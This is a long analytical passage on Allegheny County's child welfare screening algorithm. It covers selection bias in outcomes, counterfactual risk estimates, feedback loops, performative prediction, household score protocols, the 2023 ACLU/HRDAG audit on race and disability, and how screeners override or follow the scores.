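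De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this problem in Allegheny County's data. They took the first referral for each of 47,305 children and trained one model to predict the screeners' decisions and another to predict removal. The removal model predicted fairly low risk for children whose referrals the screeners were almost certain to close, so the two models agreed. Few closed referrals were that predictable, so the county had little need to correct for types of referral whose outcomes were almost never observed.

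The researchers then altered the data, keeping the real decisions and outcomes only where the predicted chance of investigation exceeded 90% and treating every other referral as rightly closed. A removal model trained on the remaining outcomes did badly on the closed referrals, and the usual test on investigated children did not reveal this. The result shows that such a failure is statistically possible, but the researchers built the data to produce it.

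They propose adding to the training data the referrals that screeners would almost always close, and assuming that none would have ended in removal. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations where outcomes were visible only for screened-in cases. Every method that learned from outcomes lost accuracy, and the one that combined outcomes with consistent human decisions did best, except in the scenario where it is known to fail. Such repairs depend on screeners agreeing because they are right, since the model will also learn any shared prejudice that leads them to agree.

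The developers first reported an accuracy of about 77% for Version 1's removal model. The test was too easy because some children in the test data had siblings in the training data. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) gives a corrected figure of 70%.

Vaithianathan and colleagues' comparison of Version 2 scores with hospital records partly makes up for missing outcomes, because it covers all 82,211 records, including those of screened-out children. But it can't show whether a predicted 40% chance of removal is accurate for a child whose referral the county closed.

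### Estimating what happens without an investigation

An investigation can also change the outcome a model is meant to predict. Suppose a county wants to know which families will be reported again within six months, and its investigators are good at getting help to families.

| | Families with serious problems | Families with minor problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reported again if not investigated | 60% | 30% |
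| Reported again if investigated | 10% | 10% |
| Share that the county investigated | 90% | 10% |
| Reported again, according to the records | 15% | 28% |

A model trained on all these records will rate the families with minor problems as nearly twice as risky. A county that relied on it would start closing the referrals of the families that most needed a visit.

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) propose estimating the risk under a fixed decision instead, in this case the decision not to investigate. They write *Y*⁰ for the outcome a family would have without an investigation, and train the model only on families the county did not investigate. In the table, this gives the correct estimates, 60% and 30%.

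The method needs three assumptions. Investigating one family must not affect the outcome of another. Every type of family must have some chance of not being investigated. And the records must contain everything that influences both the decision to investigate and the outcome without an investigation. Nobody can test that last assumption. The researchers think it may be reasonable because their data included the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. But a hesitation in a caller's voice would still violate it if the hesitation affected the decision and was also related to the child's risk.

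Testing the model is harder than training it, since *Y*⁰ is missing for every investigated family. Coston and colleagues fill the gap with a "doubly robust" estimate. For each family it starts from the model's prediction *s*₀(*X*), and for families not investigated it adds a correction:

*s*₀(*X*) + (*Y* − *s*₀(*X*)) / (1 − *π*(*X*))

Here *π*(*X*) is the estimated chance that the county would investigate such a family. If a family had an 80% chance of an investigation but did not get one, its prediction error counts five times, because the family represents itself and four similar families that the county did investigate. The average over all families will be about right if either the outcome model or the model of the county's decisions is correct.

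The researchers applied this to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline, with a new referral within six months as the outcome. Judged by the recorded outcomes, a standard model trained on all the calls looked better than the counterfactual model. By the doubly robust estimate, the counterfactual model was better, and the standard model underestimated risk. The researchers also tested how well each model identified children who had entered foster care. If the county screened in half of all calls, the standard model would catch just over half of these children and the counterfactual model 73%. Given one child who had entered foster care and one who had not, the standard model scored the first child higher 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the counterfactual model did so 62% of the time.

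These results do not describe the AFST, because neither version worked like the standard model. Version 1's re-referral model predicted new reports about screened-out children, which is close to what Coston and colleagues recommend. Version 2 predicts removal after an investigation and learns only from investigated children. Its scores carry over to other children only under assumptions that mirror those above: the records must capture whatever made screeners investigate, and every type of family must have had some chance of an investigation. When the county dropped the re-referral model, it also lost its only estimate of what happens to children who are not investigated.

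Coston and colleagues' warning about accuracy tests also applies to tests for racial bias. If the county investigates Black families more often and its investigations lower their risk, a model that correctly predicts the risk children would face without an investigation will seem to exaggerate the risk to Black children. The researchers saw this pattern in the Allegheny data, and it disappeared when they used the doubly robust test. They also found that adjusting a model until it looks equal across groups on recorded outcomes can widen the counterfactual gap.

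### A family's record and its next score

The county's past decisions limit what a model can learn, and they can also affect later scores. An investigation adds entries to a family's record, and those entries may raise the score at the next report. Developers may retrain a model on outcomes that earlier scores influenced. People who see a score may also act on it in a way that changes the outcome it predicts. These effects arise under different conditions, and a county can prevent one and still have the others.

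By design, past investigations can affect later scores through a family's record. Version 2 counts the referrals about a child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days. It also counts case openings, foster care placements and confirmed allegations recorded for other children named in the referral, mostly over similar periods. None of these variables counts investigations directly. An investigation affects the score through its recorded results, such as a confirmed allegation or an opened case, while a referral closed without an investigation adds only to the referral counts.

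In a hypothetical example, families in group A have a 40% chance of being investigated at their first report, and families in group B have a 50% chance. Each investigation raises a family's chance of being investigated at every later report by ten percentage points.

By the second report, 40% of families in group A have already had an investigation, which adds ten points to their chance of another. This raises the group's expected chance from 40% to 44%. In group B, half the families get the extra ten points, so the expected chance rises from 50% to 55%. Each report multiplies the expected chance by 1.1.

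| Expected chance of investigation | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Second report | 44% | 55% | 11 points |
| Third report | 48.4% | 60.5% | 12.1 points |

The gap grows by about a fifth over three reports, so the loop amplifies the original difference. It does not send nearly all investigations to group B, whose chance of investigation stays 1.25 times group A's. Per 100 families, three reports lead to about 132 investigations in group A and 166 in group B, compared with 120 and 150 without the loop. The loop raises the difference between the groups from 30 investigations to about 33, so most of the difference would exist without feedback.

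The effect on a single family can be larger. Two families in group A start out identical, but a screener happens to investigate one of them at both of its first two reports and the other at neither. At the third report, the first family has a 60% chance of being investigated and the second has a 40% chance, even if nothing about the children differs. Screeners in Allegheny County did treat similar referrals differently before the county introduced the tool.

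Both the size and the direction of the ten-point increase are assumptions. If investigators brought useful help and each visit lowered the chance of a later investigation by ten points, the gap would shrink from 10 to 9 to 8.1 points. Allegheny County states that receiving a service can raise or lower a score, depending on who received it, for how long and how recently. In a survey during the tool's first year, some screeners doubted the scores because the tool could not account for families whose situation was improving with help from services.

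### Retraining and the case of predictive policing

A model trained only once cannot be distorted by the effects of its own scores. This was true of Version 2 at launch, because its developers followed the children's outcomes only until 31 July 2016, and the county began using the tool in August. People made the screening decisions in its training data. A later model trained on newer referrals could be distorted, because children with low scores would enter the data less often. The data would then contain fewer cases showing that an earlier version had underestimated a child's risk.

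The best-known demonstration of how far such a loop can go is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). It represents a city as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

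Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in neighbourhood A and an 11% chance in neighbourhood B. A fair division, in proportion to those chances, would send the officer to B on 52.4% of days. Ensign and colleagues prove that in their model the officer eventually goes to B every day, because more visits produce more recorded crimes, which lead to more visits. If the crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the model's starting values. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, the district with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols across two districts but ended up with all of them.

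The result changes a great deal when residents report crimes, because those reports come in regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the black neighbourhood 53.6% of the patrols in this example, only about one percentage point more than its fair share. The distortion grows when the neighbourhoods differ more or when discovered crimes get more weight.

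Child welfare screening is much closer to this milder version. Teachers, doctors and relatives start most referrals, and the agency does not patrol neighbourhoods looking for neglect. The agency still has some influence on what gets reported, because its own workers make some of the reports and a school that knows about an investigation may watch a family more closely.

Another difference is that the urn counts crimes, so doubling the visits to a neighbourhood doubles the count even if nothing else has changed. Version 2 of the AFST estimates the share of investigated children who are later removed, and investigating twice as many children of the same kind leaves that share unchanged. The runaway result is therefore a poor forecast for Allegheny County, though it does show that a loop can turn a very small initial difference into an extreme one. The urn's arithmetic fits the AFST's predictors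 better than the outcome it estimates, because a family's past referrals and case openings are counts.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards a larger share of the crimes discovered where police patrol more often. If the police go to one neighbourhood on 90% of days and another on 10%, the analyst discards 90% of the crimes discovered in the first and 10% of those discovered in the second. In the simulations, this brought the patrols back to roughly the right shares. A child welfare agency could do something similar by giving more weight to investigated children whose scores had made an investigation unlikely, provided that it still investigated some children with such scores.

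### When a displayed score changes the outcome

A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. If *θ* stands for the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of records and outcomes that results when people use that model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the population it has helped to create:

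PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *Z* is a case, with its records and outcome, and *ℓ* measures the error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on *D*(*θ*) produces the same model.

In a hypothetical county, investigators and judges see a child's predicted risk of removal. Without a score, a court would remove 20% of a certain group of children. Each percentage point of predicted risk shown adds 0.3 percentage points to the removal rate. The first model, trained on old records, correctly predicts 20%. Showing this prediction raises the rate to 26%. A retrained model then predicts 26%, which raises the rate to 27.8%. Further rounds bring it to about 28.6%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

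At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, but the score causes three in ten of the removals. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. The model works as specified, and the extra removals happen because its output is shown to people who can bring about the removals it predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles like this if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point) and if a small change to the model changes the population only slightly. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the example, the predictions would climb towards 100% if each displayed point added a full point to the removal rate.

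A stable model does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a coin whose bias shifts towards the model's prediction. The model with the smallest error makes more extreme predictions than the stable one, because these make the coin more biased and its result easier to predict. A developer who judged a removal model only by its errors could in principle favour more extreme predictions for the same reason.

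Predictions can also defeat themselves. A high score might prompt help that keeps a child at home, and the prediction would then look wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the term *performative* covers self-defeating forecasts as well as self-fulfilling ones. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however strongly predictions affect outcomes, but also that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

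One way to avoid this problem is to predict what would happen if nobody used the tool. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, retraining leaves such a model essentially unchanged. Coston and colleagues' method is similar, but it predicts what would happen without an investigation rather than without a score.

These theorems are about mathematical models, but there is some direct evidence from child welfare that a score can affect removals when the right people see it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County in which showing a score to supervisors raised foster care placements among the highest-risk children. For the loop to be complete and the score to become self-fulfilling, the developers would also have to train a later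 model on those placements.

### What weakens the loop in Allegheny County

The AFST estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates, and investigators never see the score. Showing the score to screeners can change whether the county investigates, but it cannot directly change what the investigator concludes. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the two groups have little chance to talk. In 2019 the county considered showing scores to managers later in the process, which would have weakened this separation.

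Hiding the score does not prevent the other two effects. A high score can still lead to an investigation whose results enter the family's record, and it still affects which children have outcomes that a future model could learn from.

Time limits weaken the effect that past investigations have on later scores through the record. Most counts of earlier referrals, case openings and placements go back no further than 548 days, about a year and a half. The county must also erase old reports, though it keeps confirmed ones for at least five years and 120 days. But Version 2 includes some variables with no fixed period, such as whether the child has any earlier referral, and these can affect the score for as long as the record exists.

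Screener discretion helps keep the data varied. In the tool's first year, screeners sent about three in ten low-scoring referrals for investigation, so the county continued to learn what happened in homes that the model scored as low risk. A county that closed every low-scoring referral would lose that information and the chance to notice that the model was wrong about a whole group of families.

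Data since the tool's launch give limited evidence about the whole feedback loop. If past investigations strongly drove new ones, the racial gap in screening should have widened from year to year. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed sharply in the year the tool was introduced, then widened part of the way back. The later widening fits a feedback loop, but it could also have come from new versions of the model or changes in how staff used it. Among the highest-scoring referrals, the gap stayed narrower. The tool's overall effect on the gap was also similar for families with no report in the previous 12 months, whose recent history had the least chance to raise their scores.

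## How a probability becomes a default decision

The AFST's model estimates each child's probability of removal, but the screener never sees it. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and keeps only the highest score in the household. For some families it then replaces the number with a notice and fills in a decision that stands unless someone changes it. The county could alter any of these steps without retraining the model, and doing so would change which homes investigators visit.

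### What a score of 20 means

A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%, but that rank does not show how likely removal is. In the test data for Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that about 55% of cases with a score of 20 ended in placement within two years. In Douglas County, Colorado, the same score meant a 35% chance, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). A worker there who took a 20 to mean that removal was likely would be wrong even if the model were exactly right, because 65 of every 100 children with that score would stay at home.

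Each score covers the same number of children but a different range of probabilities. In Douglas County, children with the eight lowest scores all had less than a 5% chance of removal to foster care, while the other twelve scores spanned about 30 percentage points. A rise in score from 2 to 8 therefore adds less than five percentage points to a child's chance of removal, while a six-point rise higher up the scale adds about 15 percentage points on average.

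Douglas County partly solved this problem by showing staff the predicted removal rate next to the score. In Allegheny County, the screener sees the score on a bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20.

The cut-offs for Version 2's score bands come from children referred between 2010 and 2014, so a child who scored 20 in 2021 would have ranked in the top 5% of that group. If the families reported to the hotline have changed since then, the share of children who score 20 today could be well above or below 5%.

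### One score for the whole household

Under Version 1, a household's highest score could come from either model, so it could reflect one child's chance of a new report even if another child had the higher chance of removal. Version 2's maximum is the highest removal score among the children.

Taking the highest of several numbers pushes scores up. Scores from 15 to 20 make up six of the 20 bands, so by construction they cover 30% of children. But Allegheny County DHS reported that under Version 1, 47% of Black children and 39% of White children scored in that range. Changes in the families reported may account for some of the excess, but taking the higher of two scores would produce some of it even without them.

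Family size has a similar effect. Three of the 20 bands are 18 or above, so a typical child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings always get the same score, the chance that a family has a child who scores that high is also 15%, however many children it has. If their scores are independent, the chance that none of *n* children reaches 18 is 0.85 to the power *n*. For three children that is 61.4%, so the chance that at least one reaches 18 is 38.6%.

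| Children in the family | Chance of a score of 18 or more if siblings score the same | Chance if siblings' scores are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 15% | 55.6% |

Real families fall between these extremes. Siblings usually share their parents' jail and treatment records, but they differ in age, in their birth records and in their own history with the agency. Rittenhouse and colleagues count an average of 2.3 children per GPS referral. With that many children, the two extremes would put 15% and about 31% of referrals in the high-risk group. Version 2 put 24% there, roughly midway between them. This is only a rough check, because it treats every family as average and ignores the age limits in the county's rules.

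The county has a good reason to look at every child. Its staff had to assess all the children on a referral long before the tool existed, and an investigator visits the whole household. A sibling's score of 3 does not justify skipping the visit if another child is in serious danger.

The highest score among a household's children does not estimate the household's risk. If each of three siblings independently has a 10% chance of removal, the chance that a court removes at least one is 27%. An only child with a 20% chance gets a higher score than any of the three, although that household is less likely to lose a child. Using the highest score can therefore rank a large family too low by this measure, even though large families reach a score of 18 more often. Siblings often enter care together, which would narrow the difference, but the screener can't work out the household's risk or the size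 of this effect from a single number.

### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

Allegheny County attached a default decision to the highest scores from the start. Under Version 1, the screen marked some referrals as "mandatory screen-ins", though supervisors could override them. Only the removal score counted towards this label, so a family could score 20 on the re-referral model without receiving it.

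Version 2 introduced the current high-risk protocol, which adds an age condition, and a low-risk protocol that recommends closing a referral. The cut-offs have changed since then.

| Period | Investigation is the default if | Closing the referral is the default if |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | The highest removal score is 18 or more | No such rule |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | The highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger | The highest score is 10 or less and every child is at least 12 |
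| From October 2019 | The highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16 | The highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7 |

Accounts of these rules differ slightly. Vaithianathan and colleagues define the high-risk group as families with a child aged 16 or younger, but the on-screen notice refers to children under 16. In 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also gave the limit as under 16, so the apparent change in 2019 may be imprecise wording. For the first low-risk rule, Rittenhouse and colleagues give a limit of less than 11 in their main text and less than 10 in a note.

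The screener's display depends on which rule applies. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported the shares below for the rules introduced with Version 2.

| Rule that applies | What the screener sees | What happens by default | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | A notice, with no number | Investigation, unless a supervisor overrides it in writing | 24% |
| Low-risk protocol | A notice recommending a screen-out, with no number | Closure, though staff can investigate without a supervisor's special approval | 4% |
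| Neither | The score on the green-to-red bar | No default | 72% |

If the older brother had scored 18 instead of 16, the screener would have seen the high-risk notice, with investigation already selected. The low-risk protocol could not have applied to this family even if both boys had scored 1, because the younger is only five.

The high-risk notice does not show the score, so the screener cannot tell a family at 18 from a family at 20, or whether one child or all of them scored that high. Different children can also meet the notice's two conditions. If a 17-year-old scores 18 and a four-year-old sibling scores 2, the older child meets the score condition and the younger one meets the age condition. The bar shows numbers above 17 only when every child is too old for the high-risk protocol.

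Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the notices on past referrals that the county had investigated. Among referrals that Version 2 would have marked high-risk, 47.6% had at least one child placed in foster care within two years, according to the report's results table, though its text gives about 43%. On either figure, more than half of the high-risk referrals led to no placement in that time. Of the referrals that would have been marked low-risk, 7.6%, or about one in 13, ended in a placement, so a screener cannot safely disregard what a caller says because the referral is marked low-risk.

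The county decides that a 48% chance of removal is grounds for an investigation, and no statistical method can determine how many needless visits are worth making to find one more child in danger.

The county has not always been clear about how firm the default is. An earlier version of the tool's web page told residents that the county "must" investigate the allegations when a score reached the top range. But Allegheny County DHS's FAQ says supervisors have full discretion at every score, and they regularly override the default.

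### The 2023 audit

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, is an outside audit of these steps by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Truth commissions and international criminal tribunals have used HRDAG's statistical work.

At the auditors' request, the county gave them nearly the same referral records from 2010 to 2014 that the developers had used for Version 2. The records had about 800 variables. The county also supplied the weights of several versions and three months of live data from early 2021. Most of the analysis concerns the model in use in July 2021, which the auditors call Version 2.1. Rittenhouse and colleagues date Version 3 from July 2019, so the two groups appear to number the versions differently.

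The auditors start with an imaginary family of three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. Without changing the model, the county could show the screener all three scores or only the alleged victim's score of 5. Under the county's actual rules, the screener sees a high-risk notice for the whole family.

The auditors tested how much such choices matter by comparing six combinations of scoring rule and outcome. The scoring rules used each child's own score, the household's highest score, the alleged victim's score or the protocol label. The outcome was the removal of either that child or any child on the referral. The tool often looked best when the auditors used each child's own score and outcome, which is how the developers had reported its accuracy. When they measured it in ways closer to how it is used, it sometimes ranked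 families less accurately, produced more false positives and showed larger racial differences in performance.

#### Race

When the auditors gave every child an individual score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. Household scoring raised scores for everyone, but more for Black households, so 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households were rated high-risk. Black households also scored higher than non-Black households of the same size, so family size does not explain the difference. Among referrals that named at least five people, the protocol would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households.

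The auditors follow the county's method and count a household as Black if the records list at least one person on the referral as Black. A large mixed household is therefore more likely to be counted as Black than a small one, so the comparison between households of the same size is more informative.

The developers had checked how well the model ranked Black children against other Black children, and non-Black children against other non-Black children. Because the hotline ranks everyone on one scale, the auditors also compared children of one group who entered foster care with children of the other group who stayed at home. They concluded that the tool performed significantly worse for Black people on this test.

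Some variables stay with a person permanently, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail, even without a conviction. That variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of other households. The figures for any history of juvenile probation were 27% and 9%. The household rule strengthens the effect, because each additional person on a referral adds another chance of finding such a record.

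The auditors then retrained the model without these permanent markers, and its accuracy at ranking pairs of children fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Removing all the juvenile probation data had the same small effect on accuracy, and it cut by more than 10% the share of families with such a history who would be labelled high-risk. For referrals with five or more people, however, dropping the permanent markers only narrowed the racial gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so these variables were not its main cause.

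#### Disability

Version 2.1 used three variables from behavioural health records, which cover mental health and drug treatment. Two record whether the child or the alleged perpetrator has any such history, and the third counts the days since a parent last used a service. The auditors treat all three as directly related to disability because some of the conditions behind these records qualify as disabilities under federal law, though the variables do not identify who has a disability.

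Researchers found people in the data who were identical on every variable in the model except the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health history. Those with the history scored zero to three points higher. Three points would raise a child's score from 15, where the screener has a free choice, to 18, where an investigation may become the default. When the researchers retrained the model without any behavioural health data, its accuracy barely changed.

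#### Design choices as policy choices

The ACLU argues that decisions of this kind are policy decisions, even when developers present them as technical. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the developers called their threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". A later paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, including two of the developers, called the use of 20 bands "not a principled decision". The auditors reason that if several models are equally accurate, accuracy cannot be the basis for choosing one over another. An agency that leaves the choice to its contractors lets them decide, without public debate, whom to investigate.

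The developers' tests support the claim that equally accurate models can treat families differently. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared three methods that each ranked pairs of children correctly about 76% of the time. The methods labeled between 23.8% and 26.2% of referrals high-risk, but they did not pick the same families. The county chose LASSO partly because its simple list of weights is easier to run and debug than hundreds of linked decision trees. That is a sensible reason, but it means that ease of software maintenance helped determine which families would get the high-risk notice.

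The same fact weakens the audit's claim that the disputed variables could be removed with almost no downside. The accuracy figure is an average over all pairs of children, most of whom are far from the cut-off, so it is a poor guide to who would gain or lose a high-risk label. A retrained model might spare some families a needless visit and miss some children in serious danger, and its average accuracy could still be 73.7%. Testing the claim would require comparing the families on which the two models disagree and finding out what happened to their children.

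It is only partly fair to say that the county hid policy behind technical language. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the protocols under the heading "Policy" in their report, and the county published the cut-offs and held six meetings about the project, inviting the ACLU to some of them. But the choice of bands and algorithm appears in the technical parts of the report. Few residents would read those parts or recognise that these choices affect who gets investigated.

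### Replies and later changes

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received no response to their findings by the time they published. The county did defend its use of disability data to Ho and Burke of the Associated Press, saying that such data, when included, "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need additional support. The tool's developers deferred to the county's answers.

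The first part of this defence does not answer the audit's point, because a variable can predict removal and still add almost nothing to a model that already contains many related variables. The retraining suggested that this was the case here. The second part is a reason to offer help, but an investigation is the way of offering it most likely to frighten a parent who has sought treatment.

The county's answer on race is indirect. In its 2023 summary of an outside evaluation, Allegheny County DHS reports that racial differences shrank after the tool and its accompanying policies were introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit much of the narrowing to the high-risk protocol. These findings are compatible with the audit, because they compare the tool with screeners who had no score, whereas the auditors compared it with other ways of building it. The tool could have narrowed a gap that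 people had created and still left it wider than a different design would.

One critical account, HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, mistakenly lists race among the factors in the risk score. The AFST has no race variable, and the audit's findings on race concern other records and the household rule.

By the time the audit appeared, the county had replaced the model that the auditors studied. According to the ACLU, the new version includes recorded diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders, as Version 1 did. The developers had announced in 2019 that they were working to bring such data back. The objection about disability therefore applies at least as strongly to the new model.

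In April 2024, ten months after the audit was published, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described the same score and age cut-offs that the auditors had examined. The county's current online guide describes the tool as a support for professional judgment and does not mention the protocols or the audit.

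## How screening staff use and override the score

Staff make the decision and can override the score in either direction, which is the usual answer to worries about the model's mistakes. This safeguard depends on staff being able to tell a bad score from a good one. Researchers have found signs that they can, but also signs that they add errors of their own or ignore the scores altogether.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

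A technical fault in the first version of the AFST created an accidental test of how screeners respond to wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero when a family's record held another value, so the model calculated scores from incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still open the underlying records, which were correct.

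De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals on which staff had a choice. Among referrals with similar displayed scores, the chance of an investigation differed a good deal. If staff had simply followed the displayed scores, those chances would have been similar, whether or not the scores were right.

| Referrals | Share that staff sent for investigation |
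|---|---|
| Marked as mandatory investigations | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

When a referral should have carried the mandatory label, screening staff were about equally likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw, even if the score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators, who never see the score, tended to agree with the screeners' decisions. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

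This does not prove that screeners noticed the errors. The correct score is based on records they could read, so a screener who relied on those records and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern. But staff as a whole did not ignore the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the referrals that would have received the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the referrals with that label, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

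Staff limited the damage from a failed component, though they still investigated more than half of the families it had wrongly marked. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could see the raw records, had learned to screen without a score and were free to disagree with the score.

Screeners lose the first of those advantages when the model behaves as specified. During the fault, they could look up the correct information in the database. If a score is misleading because of what the county chose to predict, a screener who checks the records will find the same jail booking and old referrals that the model used.

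### What the algorithm would have done alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) uses the corrected scores to compare staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child on a referral with a score of 15 or more.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
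|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The rule alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Using 15 as the cut-off makes the staff look slightly better by comparison, because the rule would have had a smaller gap at nearly every other cut-off from 10 to 20. Staff decisions still had a smaller gap than the rule at every cut-off in that range.

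However, a narrower gap does not by itself show careful judgment. Staff departed from the rule for about 36% of children. If they had chosen those children at random, the rule's rates of 71% and 51% would have become about 56% and 50%, narrowing the gap to less than six points. Any disagreement unrelated to race pulls the two rates together. The figures also do not show which gap matches the real difference in danger.

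The researchers also observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021, which gave better evidence that staff had reasons for disagreeing with the score. One screener recommended investigating a mother of four despite a score of 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, untreated dental problems and a recent truancy complaint. Any one or two of these would not have been enough. Another wanted to close a referral that scored 20 because the child was already in custody, which made an investigation pointless. Most of the staff thought the tool scored families with long public records too high and families without them too low. Some said they also took into account that some callers report Black families too readily.

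Some of these corrections rested on mistaken ideas about the tool. One screener said it ignored the current allegation, and another said a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. By 2021 the model included the type of allegation, though not the details of a call. It no longer used public benefits data, but it still used other signs of poverty. Screeners who adjust for a flaw that the developers have already reduced may overcorrect.

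The rule's decisions were slightly more accurate than those of staff, matching later outcomes for 51.0% of children compared with 46.5%. A decision to investigate counted as right if a court removed the child within two years or someone made a new report within two months. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison, because the real decisions influenced those outcomes. Screeners could also do their job well and still do badly on this test, because they were looking for problems such as an empty fridge or a small child left alone, and saw little use in knowing the chance of removal within two years.

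The county responds to findings about the algorithm alone by saying that it never runs alone. In an interview for Marketplace's *Should an algorithm play a role in child welfare decisions*, the Associated Press reporter Sally Ho said that officials had repeatedly called it an advisory tool that does not make the decisions. Cheng and colleagues accept this and describe full automation as hypothetical. The county is right, so no family ever faced the 20-point gap. But this also means that the county's record on race depends on staff continuing to disagree with the score, which the high-risk protocol discourages.

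### Newer staff follow the score more closely

Some screeners disagree with the score more than others. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 28,736 Allegheny referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior screeners, who had worked on at least 300 referrals before the tool launched and at least 300 after. Sixteen were junior screeners, who had started after the launch, and the other 49 filled in temporarily.

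Among otherwise similar referrals, each additional point on the score was associated with an increase in the chance of investigation of 0.8 percentage points when a senior screener handled the call and 1.1 percentage points when a junior screener did. Across the full scale, from 1 to 20, the increase was about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners. Senior screeners investigated more at every score, by an estimated six percentage points or so at a score of 13, which is about average.

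The senior staff may trust their own reading of the records more, since they learned the job without a score. They may also get harder calls. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes assign complex referrals to experienced staff, and the score may not capture that complexity. The researchers had no measure of which decisions were right, so closer agreement with the score could be a strength or a weakness.

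Experience made no clear difference to how well staff handled the wrong scores. Among referrals without the mandatory label, all three groups investigated about 14 or 15 percentage points more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. When the score was too high, they treated the referral much as if the score were correct. Staff therefore compensated far better for scores that understated the danger than for scores that exaggerated it, and exaggerated scores can lead to investigations of homes where nothing is wrong.

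Screening decisions also followed the score more closely in 2019. Among otherwise similar referrals about Black and White children, one extra point on the score was associated with an investigation rate 0.6 percentage points higher up to July 2018, and 1.9 percentage points higher between February and December 2019. Cheng and Chouldechova say the fault was repaired in February 2019, but Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct from the end of 2017. Staff may have relied more on the score once it matched the records. Version 2 and its notices had also arrived by then, and either could explain the change.

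The Social Science Research Council warns in an overview of US legislation that algorithmic systems can replace workers' judgment and leave them less skilled. Nobody has shown this in Allegheny County, but many of the people who corrected the wrong scores in 2017 had learned to screen without the tool. That group can only shrink, so fewer of them would be there to correct a future fault.

### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

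Screening records show what staff decided, but not what they said when the score came up. Eiermann and colleagues obtained recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams of caseworkers discuss each referral and decide together. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score in its trial of the tool. Researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 referrals.

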